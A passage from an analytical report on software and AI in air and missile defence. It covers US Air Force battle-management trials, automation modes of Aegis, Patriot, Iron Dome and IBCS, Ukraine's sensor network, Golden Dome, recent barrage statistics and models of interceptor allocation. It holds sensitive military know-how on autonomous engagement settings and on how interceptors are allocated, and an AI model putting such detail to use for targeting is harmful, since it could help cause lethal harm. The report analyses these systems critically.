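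Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that led the trial, said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. The software delivered its full set of plans 120 times faster than staff delivered theirs. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. These figures probably measure different things, and the Air Force hasn't published the data that would explain them.

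Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At five seconds per solution, a person would need 25 minutes to review those for one problem. Having so many solutions is therefore useful only if the software ranks them well enough that the crew can look at just the first few.

In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software was as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", giving the example of infrared weapons in cloudy weather, and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

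Both accounts could be true, because people make unworkable plans too. Neither Henley nor Claude gave an overall error rate. Henley came closest, saying that a single fix would have raised one program's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, so 70% is the better guide to how that program performed.

Even if only 70% of its plans are valid, the software could save a lot of time. If an experienced person needs a minute to check each plan, they would find a valid one after about 1.4 checks on average. Including the eight seconds of computing, that would take roughly a minute and a half, about a tenth of the 16 minutes. But it would still leave almost no time to fire at a cruise missile 100 seconds away.

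This calculation also assumes that each plan is right or wrong independently of the others. If the software ignores cloud, all ten plans may use infrared weapons, and moving to the next one won't help. A checker who is thinking about range and fuel rather than the weather could easily miss the mistake. Claude blamed the short development time for such errors and expected later versions to make fewer of them.

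### DASH 3: building whole plans

The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. A plan to send a bomber, for example, had to include a route, refuelling, intelligence support and a way to suppress the enemy's air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Six companies and one military team built the software. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain and, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, ranged from junior to senior.

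Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best program's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans. Ohlund described the software as up to 90% faster, which doesn't quite match these times, since going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%.

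Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same guidance and weapons data, about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered it when they had to decide. The 48% therefore measures how a mixed group did on unfamiliar problems, and is weak evidence of how a missile defence crew would do at its own job.

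The best program also had a lot of help from its developers, who had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time of under a minute doesn't appear to include that work. The preparation time might not matter for interceptors whose performance the defenders already know, because engineers could prepare the data months ahead, but it would matter if the enemy introduced a new missile and the crew had to update the data overnight.

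Comparing the best program with typical people favours the software. Suppose seven programs were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The best score would average about 90% through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the average score of all seven programs would better indicate what a buyer could expect. Henley doesn't report that average, or say who judged the plans and whether they knew which came from software.

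The trial also did little to settle the weather problem from DASH 2, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Software that can replan around a closed airfield may still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or invented answers. Breaking Defense notes that giving the software a checked set of data is a well-known way to reduce them.

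First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a US participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work. Such plans would suit a planner who has an hour to improve them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

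### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger trial called MASH, which involved six companies and a military team. One program identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the full plan. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs. Members of the Space Force worked in the crews for the first time.

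In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. Henley gives no overall results, only this one team's experience, and the team had a week of practice between the two figures. The faster rate is about ten minutes per task, which might be quick enough for a slow drone 40 km away but not for a cruise missile.

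Errors can also accumulate when programs are joined. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 73%. A figure for the whole chain would therefore be more useful than one for each part. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and initial trends resembled the earlier results.

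In another trial, in July 2026, software had to recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action, according to a photo caption in Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The laboratory's software measured each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have the data for a proper comparison, but the article gives no performance figures.

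Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the trial, said well-designed software could free an operator's attention. She also said workload data from the trial supported the crew's view that decisions are equally hard in air and space operations (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Ohlund wants future trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

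### Would the same gains appear in a barrage?

The DASH results are good evidence that software can search through many options faster than people can, including some that people wouldn't have thought of. Tests of optimisers had already shown this for interceptor allocation.

The trials don't show whether a crew with the software would stop more missiles. That depends on whether the tracks are right, whether the crew can check the advice in time, and whether it can keep watching the airspace while checking. A trial could measure this by running the same barrage against crews with and without the software, then counting the missiles that got through and the interceptors used. The published DASH results instead give the number of plans crews produced and the minutes they took.

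Sixteen minutes is also the wrong baseline for estimating how much time software could save an air defence crew. If a crew already takes 15 seconds to choose a shot, software that answers instantly can save at most 15 seconds. If the crew spends ten seconds checking the answer, the saving falls to five seconds, but that would still be worthwhile because the crew could deal with ten cruise missiles in 100 seconds instead of six.

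### When help takes attention

Controlled experiments are smaller than the Air Force trials but better at showing how a tool affects its user. In the frigate experiment, Vallières and colleagues gave 25 of the 51 students a table beside the radar screen that automatically listed every change, while the other 26 had only the radar screen. In earlier studies, where spotting changes was the only task, this table had worked better than four other tools.

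When the students also had to rate threats and schedule shots, those with the table missed more changes than those without it and felt under more strain. In another experiment on the same simulator, where noticing changes was again the only task, the table helped. A tool can therefore help with one task when that task is tested alone and still make the whole job harder. This is a particular concern for software that handles one step of battle management, as most of the DASH tools did at first.

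*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a language model. In its simulation, the player guarded a site on the ground, but the job was comparable to air defence. The player had one drone, one patrol boat, one guard, one armed unit and one emergency vehicle, and had to decide what to send to each threat. At low load, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. At high load there were 14, and several could be active at once.

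Ten employees of CAE, which makes the simulation, played both versions with and without the assistant. None had military experience. The order of the runs varied between players, so practice should not have favoured playing with or without the assistant. The assistant suggested the next step in text, usually within about ten seconds, and answered typed questions.

| Load | Assistant | Threats investigated | Threats resolved |
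|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 100% | 80% |
| Low | Yes | 96% | 76% |
| High | No | 83.6% | 42.1% |
| High | Yes | 67.1% | 41.4% |

At high load, players investigated about two fewer threats out of 14 with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant difference, but resolved almost the same number. They may have investigated fewer because the assistant drew their attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They also trusted the assistant less at high load.

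Most of the AI's suggestions seemed sensible to Price and colleagues, but its output was sometimes fabricated. When a player asked whether more armed units were available, it answered yes, although there was only one. It also had no data on where the units were, so it couldn't recommend the nearest.

Ten novices are too few to support firm conclusions, and the models, OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o, are now well out of date. A current model would probably give better advice, but players would still have to look away from the map to read it. Price and colleagues think a better display could reduce this distraction.

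Two newer experiments come closer to the decisions air defence crews make. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public classified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst, as a test of automation bias. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which players divide a limited number of aircraft between attack and defence once a minute. Two AI advisers, one for each side of the battle, send recommendations by chat based only on information from their own regions. The player can see the enemy aircraft in both regions and must decide what to do when both advisers recommend using the same aircraft. A battle manager with separate software for drones and ballistic missiles could face the same conflict over interceptors, with much less than a minute to resolve it.

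## What do systems in service decide by themselves?

In the Air Force trials, the software only gave advice, but several air defences already in service can fire without a further order. The oldest have been able to since the 1980s. These systems rely mostly on rules that people wrote in advance and on calculations of where a target is heading, rather than on learned models. The table summarises what is publicly known about the main ones.

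| System | What the software works out | What it can fire without a further command | What people set beforehand | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (warships) | Tracks, threats, which weapon suits which threat | The ship's missiles, if an automatic rule is active | Rules on which tracks to engage | Fixed rules and trajectory calculations; pairing method not public |
| Patriot | Tracks, impact points, order of engagement | Its interceptors, in automatic mode | Mode, defended sites, identification criteria | Fixed rules and trajectory calculations |
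| Iron Dome | Where each rocket will land | Its interceptors, if the crew allows it | Areas to protect | Trajectory calculations and thresholds; assignment method not public |
| IBCS | One set of tracks from many radars | Unclear; operators normally order engagements | Defended sites and engagement rules | Sensor fusion and rules; assignment method not public |
| Ukraine's network | A shared picture of the sky | Nothing, as far as is known; crews fire | Sectors and crew positions | A mixture, with learned models for some recognition |

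### Aegis: rules that a crew switches on

Aegis is the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers and on some allied warships. The US Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that works "from detection to kill". Its radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The Navy put the first development model of that radar on a test ship in 1973, so this kind of automation is much older than today's AI.

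The crew controls the automation through what the Navy calls doctrine, a set of if-then rules that officers load and activate. Under a hypothetical rule, the system might engage any track that gives no friendly reply, flies faster than 200 m/s, stays below 500 m and will pass within 2 km of the ship. Using speed alone would be dangerous because airliners cruise at about 250 m/s. The height limit excludes cruising airliners, and those below 500 m are taking off or landing, so they fly much more slowly. But a friendly fighter coming home low and fast with a broken transponder would meet every condition.

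*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for ships' combat-system manuals, explains that crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". It also requires the manuals to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of pairing threats with weapons. It wasn't written specifically for Aegis, but Aegis offers a similar range of settings. In Auto-Special, the most automatic, the ship fires at any track that meets an active rule unless someone stops it. In the other settings, the software prepares the engagement and a person gives the order. A captain can therefore let the ship fire by itself at low, fast missiles while requiring a person's approval for everything else.

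The software also has to allocate equipment. Some naval missiles home in on radar energy reflected from the target, so a radar on the ship, called an illuminator, must point a beam at the target in the last seconds. US destroyers carry three illuminators. If each interception needs one for ten seconds, the ship can complete at most 18 interceptions a minute, and the software has to time the launches so that an illuminator is free as each missile nears its target. Newer missiles with their own radar avoid this limit.

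Other US ships, including aircraft carriers, use the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS). According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a Navy training course, SSDS combines reports from several radars, a radio-signal detector and the friend-or-foe receiver, then ranks the threats. It recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. It can also start jamming or launch decoys.

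This is mostly fixed rules and ordinary calculation. However, the Navy doesn't publish how Aegis chooses between two suitable weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether it compares whole plans, as an optimiser would, or assigns weapons to targets one at a time.

### Patriot and Iron Dome: where will it land?

Once its motor has burned out, a simple rocket or ballistic missile follows a curve set by gravity and air resistance. A few seconds of radar tracking are enough to predict roughly where it will land. Patriot and Iron Dome use that prediction to decide which threats to intercept.

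A Patriot battery's software compares the predicted impact points of ballistic missiles with a list of defended sites, works out how long the battery can wait before firing, and ranks the targets. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes. Crews can use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft. This division doesn't prevent every error, because the software can mistake an aircraft for a missile. Crews of both Patriot batteries and Aegis ships have shot down aircraft by mistake.

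Before an attack, the crew enters the defended sites, the corridors for friendly aircraft, the identification criteria and the number of interceptors to fire at each target. That last setting can matter as much as any decision made during the attack. Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and 12 equally dangerous missiles arrive. If the crew has set two interceptors per missile, the battery runs out after engaging eight, and 4.7 missiles get through on average. If it instead fired one at each missile and used the remaining four for second shots, only 2.8 would get through on average. With the two-interceptor setting, the battery fires a second shot at the first missile and none at the ninth, even though nobody has decided that this is the better use of an interceptor.

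Israel's Iron Dome makes more use of the predicted impact point because it was built for attacks by large numbers of cheap, inaccurate rockets, many of which land in fields. Its radar measures the start of each flight, its software predicts where the rocket will land, and the system ignores rockets predicted to miss the protected areas. By the Israeli military's count, militants fired 1,506 rockets during the fighting with Gaza in November 2012, of which 875 fell in open areas and Iron Dome intercepted 421. Firing at every rocket would have used far more interceptors for almost no benefit.

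The prediction is never exact, so someone has to choose a safety margin. If the typical error is 200 m and the predicted impact point is 300 m outside a town, the rocket still has about a 7% chance of landing in the town. At 400 m the chance is about 2%. A wider margin protects the town better but uses more interceptors on rockets that would have landed in fields. The margin may need to change during a war, because a commander with full magazines can use a wider one than a commander who is running out of interceptors.

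This method suits unguided rockets but is much less useful against drones and missiles that can steer. A drone can cross ten kilometres of farmland and then turn towards a power station.

Iron Dome can run automatically, but public accounts differ on whether the crew normally approves each launch or only stops mistaken ones. Predicting where a rocket will land is a physics calculation with a threshold applied to the result, and doesn't require a learned model. How the system assigns interceptors among the dangerous rockets isn't public.

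### IBCS: any radar, any launcher

A traditional Patriot battery depends on its own radar. If a hill hides a cruise missile from that radar, the launchers can't engage it, even when another radar 20 km away can see it clearly. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, is meant to remove this restriction. It combines data from all connected radars into one set of tracks, accurate enough to guide an interceptor from any connected launcher that can reach the target.

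This can help more than a better assignment program in one battery. Suppose a northern battery detects six missiles and a southern one detects two others. Each battery has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7.

| Arrangement | Best plan | Missiles that get through on average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate batteries | North fires one interceptor at each of four missiles; South fires two at each of its two | 3.4 |
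| Connected batteries | One interceptor at each of the eight missiles | 2.4 |

Each separate battery already has the best possible plan for what it can detect, so a better algorithm would not help. Connecting the batteries cuts the loss by 29%, provided the southern interceptors can reach the northern missiles, whereas switching between the good optimisers described earlier would make almost no difference.

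The network also prevents duplicate shots. Two batteries might have two interceptors each and track the same four missiles. If each battery picks two different missiles at random, without data on the other's choices, an average of 1.7 missiles get through. If the batteries coordinate to fire one interceptor at each missile, the average falls to 1.2.

A radar further forward also gives the crew more time. In the earlier example, a cruise missile was detected 25 km away, which left time for three shots, one after another. A connected radar 20 km closer to the attacker would detect the missile 45 km from the battery. With the same interceptor and the same 30 seconds from detection to launch, the crew would have time for five shots. If each shot has a 73% kill probability, the missile's chance of getting through would fall from about 2% to 0.1%. This assumes that the interceptor can fly 28 km,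 that the network can guide it the whole way and that misses are independent.

Connection also brings risks. A jammed link can take away the extra radars just when the crew needs them, and a bad track can now mislead every launcher. Delays in one program can also spread to others. In Judson's interview *US Army’s air defense modernization boss on missiles, machine learning* (2024), Col. William Parker said that IBCS, a new radar and a new launcher system were so closely linked that "one slip" could cause a domino effect across all three. By then the Army had already approved full-rate production of IBCS, although initial operational testing had found problems that it still needed to fix.

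The Army has since continued live tests. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, reports that an air defence battalion successfully used IBCS in a missile flight test on 2 October 2025. The system's Engagement Operation Center processes the data and handles communications.

Public descriptions of IBCS mostly describe how it connects sensors and launchers, and they don't explain how the software ranks possible engagements. AI was not yet doing the operators' work in 2025. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported that the Army would start by defining what people do at every IBCS terminal and launching station, then identify the data behind those tasks. Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, wanted formations with advanced AI and remote operation ready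 for use beyond 2027. Listing the tasks first is sensible, because an operator may do things that no manual mentions, such as phoning a neighbouring unit about a track that looks odd.

### Ukraine's network of radars, microphones and crews

Ukraine built much of its air defence network during the war, from equipment not designed to work together. Radars supply some of the tracks. Microphones on poles pick up the sound of drone engines, and by 2024 Ukraine had almost 10,000 of them, at a few hundred dollars each. Civilians can report sightings with a phone app. Software such as Virazh-Planshet, which runs on tablets, shows units a shared picture of the sky. Mobile crews with machine guns use the warnings to get into position.

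Microphones are cheap and can cover the low ground that radars miss, but the sound of a drone 5 km away takes about 15 seconds to reach them. In that time, a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s moves roughly 700 m and a jet drone flying at 150 m/s moves 2.2 km. Software can correct for this by combining several microphones and estimating the drone's speed, but the correction leaves more room for error with jets. Russia's growing use of jet drones therefore makes this part of the network less useful, even if the microphones still detect every drone.

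Interceptor drones make good predictions more important. An interceptor drone flying at 80 m/s needs 100 seconds to reach a point 8 km away. In that time, a propeller drone covers 5 km and a jet drone 15 km. The interceptor can chase and catch the propeller drone, but it has to meet the jet drone from ahead, so the crew needs enough warning to launch before the jet drone arrives.

Some Ukrainian developers use a learned model to recognise engine sounds in noisy recordings, a task that suits such models. Ordinary fusion software combines the network's reports. Some interceptor drones also use learned image recognition to steer over the last stretch, after a pilot has flown them close to the target. As far as is publicly known, people still decide which battery or mobile crew should take each target, and it isn't clear how often software recommends the choice.

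Ukraine wants software to recommend more decisions. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder in June 2026 that the goal was a single operating system that would recommend decisions to human commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. Ukraine set up the centre only in March 2026, and Tsvok expected a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years. On that timetable, the network is still a collection of linked systems in late 2026. Tsvok was talking about the whole battlefield, so air defence may get recommendation software sooner or later than the rest.

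Ukraine's high shoot-down figures reflect the combined effects of the warnings, the weapons, the crews' experience and Russia's choice of drones, so they can't by themselves show how good the software is. Comparing regions with and without a new tool on the same nights would be better evidence.

### Golden Dome: who is building the control system?

The United States is trying to connect far more systems than IBCS does. Golden Dome is a planned shield for the homeland against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors and possibly interceptors in orbit. Gen. Gregory Guillot, head of US Northern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that perhaps the biggest challenge was bringing "probably a dozen or more" separate command-and-control systems together on one screen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*.

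Nine companies are building the control system. Six formed a group in about September 2025, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. GovCon Wire also links Anduril and Palantir to the software. Each company has its own contract, but they decide together who builds each part and report weekly to Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome. They can vote to remove a company that falls behind, although Guetlein's chief engineer has the final say. The government owns the agreed reference design, called the technical baseline, which should make suppliers easier to replace.

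The officials' plans for AI have grown. In August 2025 they showed companies slides in which AI would help connect existing sensors and interceptors and would speed up threat detection and tracking, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). A year later, Guetlein said the system had to combine all the sensor data, choose the best effector for each threat, carry out the engagement and assess the damage, and that this required "a bunch of artificial intelligence", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). Operators would be able to set automation anywhere "from none to fully automated".

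On 14 September 2026, Guetlein described how that setting might change. He said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning a person approves every engagement, and could become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote his remarks and object that he didn't explain who would change the setting or what would count as acceleration.

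Aegis and Patriot crews already choose between levels of automation. Golden Dome would apply this choice to many more weapons at once. Guetlein hasn't said which kind of software he means by AI, and both optimisers and learned models could do parts of the job. Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026) names one component, ApexR, which gathers sensor data and uses AI to interpret it, but doesn't describe the AI method.

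New weapons will make the choice harder. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser must keep its beam on a target for several seconds before moving to the next. If that takes five seconds, a laser can deal with at most 12 drones a minute, and the order of targets matters a great deal. The interceptors planned for orbit could reach a launching missile only if one passed within range while the missile's engine was burning. In a large attack, software would have to match hundreds of launches to a changing set of interceptors within seconds, and decide which missiles to leave to defences further along their path.

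Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but argue that the government has paid for sensors and interceptors without buying the rules that would connect them. They reviewed the contract awards and found none for such rules. The nine companies are clearly working on command and control, so the gap may be smaller than Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest. Outsiders can't check because the Pentagon hasn't published the design.

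### What the Golden Dome tests have shown

Guetlein said in March 2026 that the new control network was "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems in a live demonstration. This is a good result for software about six months into development, but it is not yet evidence that the new network allocates interceptors better than the old ones.

The programme has also held two live-fire tests. According to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026), Guetlein told reporters that the first, in autumn 2025, hit its target and confirmed the approach to command and control. The second, larger test was in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously" found, targeted and destroyed many incoming drones and cruise missiles, with help from directed-energy weapons.

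"Autonomously" could mean that the system chose the targets and fired without approval, or that it carried out a plan a person had approved. The Debrief (2026) notes that the Pentagon released no technical details. Hegseth did not give the number of targets, and a perfect record is weak evidence if there were only a few. A test against drones and cruise missiles also gives little information about how the system would perform against ballistic missiles with decoys.

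Guetlein said the test put more threats in the air than any earlier test at White Sands and met every objective he had set. He also called it a fraction of what Golden Dome must do by 2028. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, his deputy, said in August that the two tests were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest distances the military had tried. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), he said the programme wanted "to learn where failure is". A test in which the defence destroys everything can't show where it fails, so the harder tests he promised should be more informative.

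The next major test is due in 2027. No public account describes one since Guetlein's September remarks, but one could have been held in private. AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports Gibson's statement that officials deliberately discuss these tests only afterwards. In August, Guetlein warned that the programme would have to stop with what it had already delivered unless Congress found funding for the 2027 fiscal year.

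If the control system works, US forces overseas could also adopt it, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. That would bring it much closer to the nightly attacks that current defences face.

### AI in the war with Iran

The best-documented US use of AI against air and missile threats in the Iran war helped aircraft avoid Iranian defences rather than allocate interceptors. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that a small team had built the tool on the war's first day. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that software "bots" took top secret intelligence about threats, converted the relevant parts to a lower classification, and sent them to cockpits and drone control stations. This took two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when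 people did it.

That is at least 400 times faster, and the gain is easier to believe than many such figures because the old process was largely people passing information along. A warning that arrives after 20 minutes may be useless to a pilot. Conley said data showed the tool had saved many aircraft, but he didn't give the data, and nobody can directly observe which aircraft would otherwise have been lost. He described people as supervising the process instead of handling every message. Seck doesn't specify whether the bots used language models, other learned models or fixed rules.

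An air defence crew could benefit from the same kind of tool. If a satellite or an intelligence agency identifies a new missile, the kill probabilities in the crew's software may be wrong until someone updates them. Getting that information to the crew in seconds could improve the plan even if the assignment method stayed the same.

The US military is also developing AI for attack. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents meant to offer commanders new targets within seconds, and mentions continuing concerns about how much power such agents should have. Commanders usually have more time to choose what to attack than what to shoot down, so a tool that works for attack may be too slow or too hard to check for defence.

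### What companies are selling

Omnisys sells the product closest to the assignment problem in this report. The company calls its Battle Resource Optimization software "AI-driven" and says the software recommends which sites to protect first, which interceptors to use and in what order, with continuous updates during an attack. The company's announcement in EDR Magazine, *As NATO countries face a critical Air Defence challenge* (2026), says the software accounts for stocks, weapon performance, weather and threat behaviour. It can work with equipment from several manufacturers, and commanders make the final decisions.

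Omnisys doesn't explain what the AI part does, though the product's name suggests an optimiser and the inputs are the ones an optimiser would need. The company says the software avoids wasting expensive interceptors and makes stocks last longer, but it doesn't say how many interceptors were saved or what baseline it used for comparison.

The announcement describes the scale of attack that NATO is preparing for. In recent exercises, forces practised finding and following up to 1,500 targets in the first 24 hours and intercepting 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones. An attacker would send the targets in waves, so the case for software like this depends on how it performs at the peaks. If 1,500 targets were spread evenly over the day, about one would arrive each minute, which a well-organised headquarters could probably handle without new software.

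Anduril's battle management software covers more of the job. iHLS's *This AI System Helps Sensors and Missile Defenses Work as One*, which relies on another outlet's account, describes a platform that combines sensor data, ranks threats and assigns both sensors and defensive weapons. It can point a radar at a suspicious area and reassign it as the attack changes. A better look at one doubtful track may save more interceptors than a better plan for the existing tracks. Commanders can also test plans in simulation before using them.

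These are the company's claims, reported second-hand and again without performance figures. The account doesn't make clear whether a person must approve each assignment, or whether the software uses optimisation, learned models or both. A buyer would need to know, because each case requires different checks.

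## Does better allocation help when interceptors run short?

Better allocation, which software companies promise will make interceptor stocks last longer, helps most when a defence has roughly as many interceptors as there are targets. When the attack is much larger than the stock, the defence needs more interceptors or fewer incoming missiles. On 20 November 2026, Ukraine's defences stopped 94% of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia launched, but only 3 of 27 ballistic missiles. The most likely reason is that Ukraine had very few interceptors able to stop a ballistic missile, and assigning those few better would hardly have changed the result.

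### What the defences have stopped

Defenders supply nearly all the public figures, and they have reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide how many interceptors they have left. The figures below for Iran's attacks on Israel come from the Israeli military, US officials, press reports and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's interviews with US personnel. Isler describes the 2026 war with Iran but gives no totals for launches or interceptors.

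The Ukrainian Air Force counts the drones and missiles Russia launches. On 24 March 2026, Russia launched 948 drones, its record for a single day according to Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026). It also launched 34 missiles that day, according to WTOP's *Russia says it shot down almost 400 Ukrainian drones* (2026). In mid-May, Russia attacked for 30 hours. UNITED24 Media's *Russia bombards Ukraine with 1600 drones and missiles for 30 hours straight* (2026) lists 138 drones on the first night, 753 the next day, and 731 drones and missiles on the second night. The table covers the second night, using the count in Militarnyi's *Russia Fires 56 Missiles and 675 Drones at Ukraine*.

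The Polish think tank OSW (2026) describes another very large attack ten days later. *Понад 100 ракет* (Синєокий, 2026) reports Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat's figures for 20 November, and NV's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026) gives those for 1 December.

| Attack | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Interceptors used | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
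| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 120 ballistic missiles, over 30 cruise missiles, 170 to 200 or more drones | 99%, according to Israel | At least 9 ballistic missiles, which hit air bases | No total; 12 US fighters carried 88 missiles | Israeli military, US officials, Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 (12 days) | About 550 ballistic missiles, about 1,000 drones | About 86% of the ballistic missiles | More than 30 hits in populated areas | 100 to 150 US THAAD interceptors; no Israeli total | Israeli military, US press |
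| War with Iran, 2026 | No total | No total | Damage at 15 US military sites | No total; stocks need years to recover | Isler, citing the Washington Post and a Washington think tank |
| Russia on Ukraine, 24 March 2026 | 948 drones, 34 missiles | Not given | Not given | Not given | Meduza, WTOP |
| Russia on Ukraine, night of 14 May 2026 | 675 drones, 56 missiles | 652 drones, 41 missiles | 23 drones, 15 missiles | Not given | Ukrainian Air Force |
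| Russia on Ukraine, 23–24 May 2026 | 600 drones, 90 missiles | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ukrainian Air Force |
| Russia on Ukraine, 20 November 2026 | 404 drones, 84 cruise and 27 ballistic missiles | 380 drones, 79 cruise and 3 ballistic missiles | 24 drones, 5 cruise and 24 ballistic missiles | Not given | Ukrainian Air Force |
| Russia on Ukraine, 1 December 2026 | Over 100 drones, 36 cruise and 4 ballistic missiles | 23 cruise missiles; others not given | 13 cruise missiles; others not given | Not given | Ukrainian Air Force |

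For Ukraine, "not stopped" is the number launched minus the number stopped. It includes weapons that crashed or missed, so it isn't a count of hits.

Success rates also depend on what the defender counts. Israel's 99% figure for April 2024 covers everything Iran launched, most of which was slow drones. Of the about 120 ballistic missiles, nine hit, or 7.5%, compared with the 1% implied by the overall figure. A defence that deliberately ignores missiles falling in open country may also leave them out of its success rate.

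Independent counts also sometimes differ from the official ones. For 14 May, the Air Force listed 18 ballistic missiles, not counting three air-launched Kinzhals, and said it had shot down 12. Massa (2026), in *Ukraine*, calculates that Russia fired 22 or 23, which would lower the success rate from 67% to a little over half.

Ukraine now launches attacks of this size too. Russia counted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one attack, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). But Meduza points out that Russia's Defence Ministry reports only the drones it intercepts, so nobody can work out a success rate from its figures.

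### A hundred interceptors

A simple model separates the effect of coordination from the effect of interceptor stocks. The defence has 100 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8 and able to reach any target.

In the worst case, each interceptor's crew picks a target at random without knowing what the others have picked. With 60 targets, each interceptor has a 1 in 60 chance of being fired at a particular target and then a 0.8 chance of killing it. The target therefore survives one interceptor with probability 1 − 0.8/60, or about 0.987, and survives all 100 with probability (1 − 0.8/60)^100, or about 0.26. About 16 of the 60 targets get through.

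If the crews instead spread their shots evenly, 40 targets get two interceptors and 20 get one, and an average of 5.6 targets get through. With shoot-look-shoot, the defence fires one interceptor at each target, sees that about 12 have survived, and divides the remaining 40 interceptors among them. On average, only about 0.1 targets then get through.

The last column of the table gives the number of extra interceptors that crews firing at random would need to match the even spread.

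| Targets | Get through, random fire | Get through, even spread | Get through, shoot-look-shoot | Extra interceptors random fire would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.2 | almost none | 90 |
| 60 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 77 |
| 100 | 44.8 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 150 | 87.9 | 70 | 70 | 43 |
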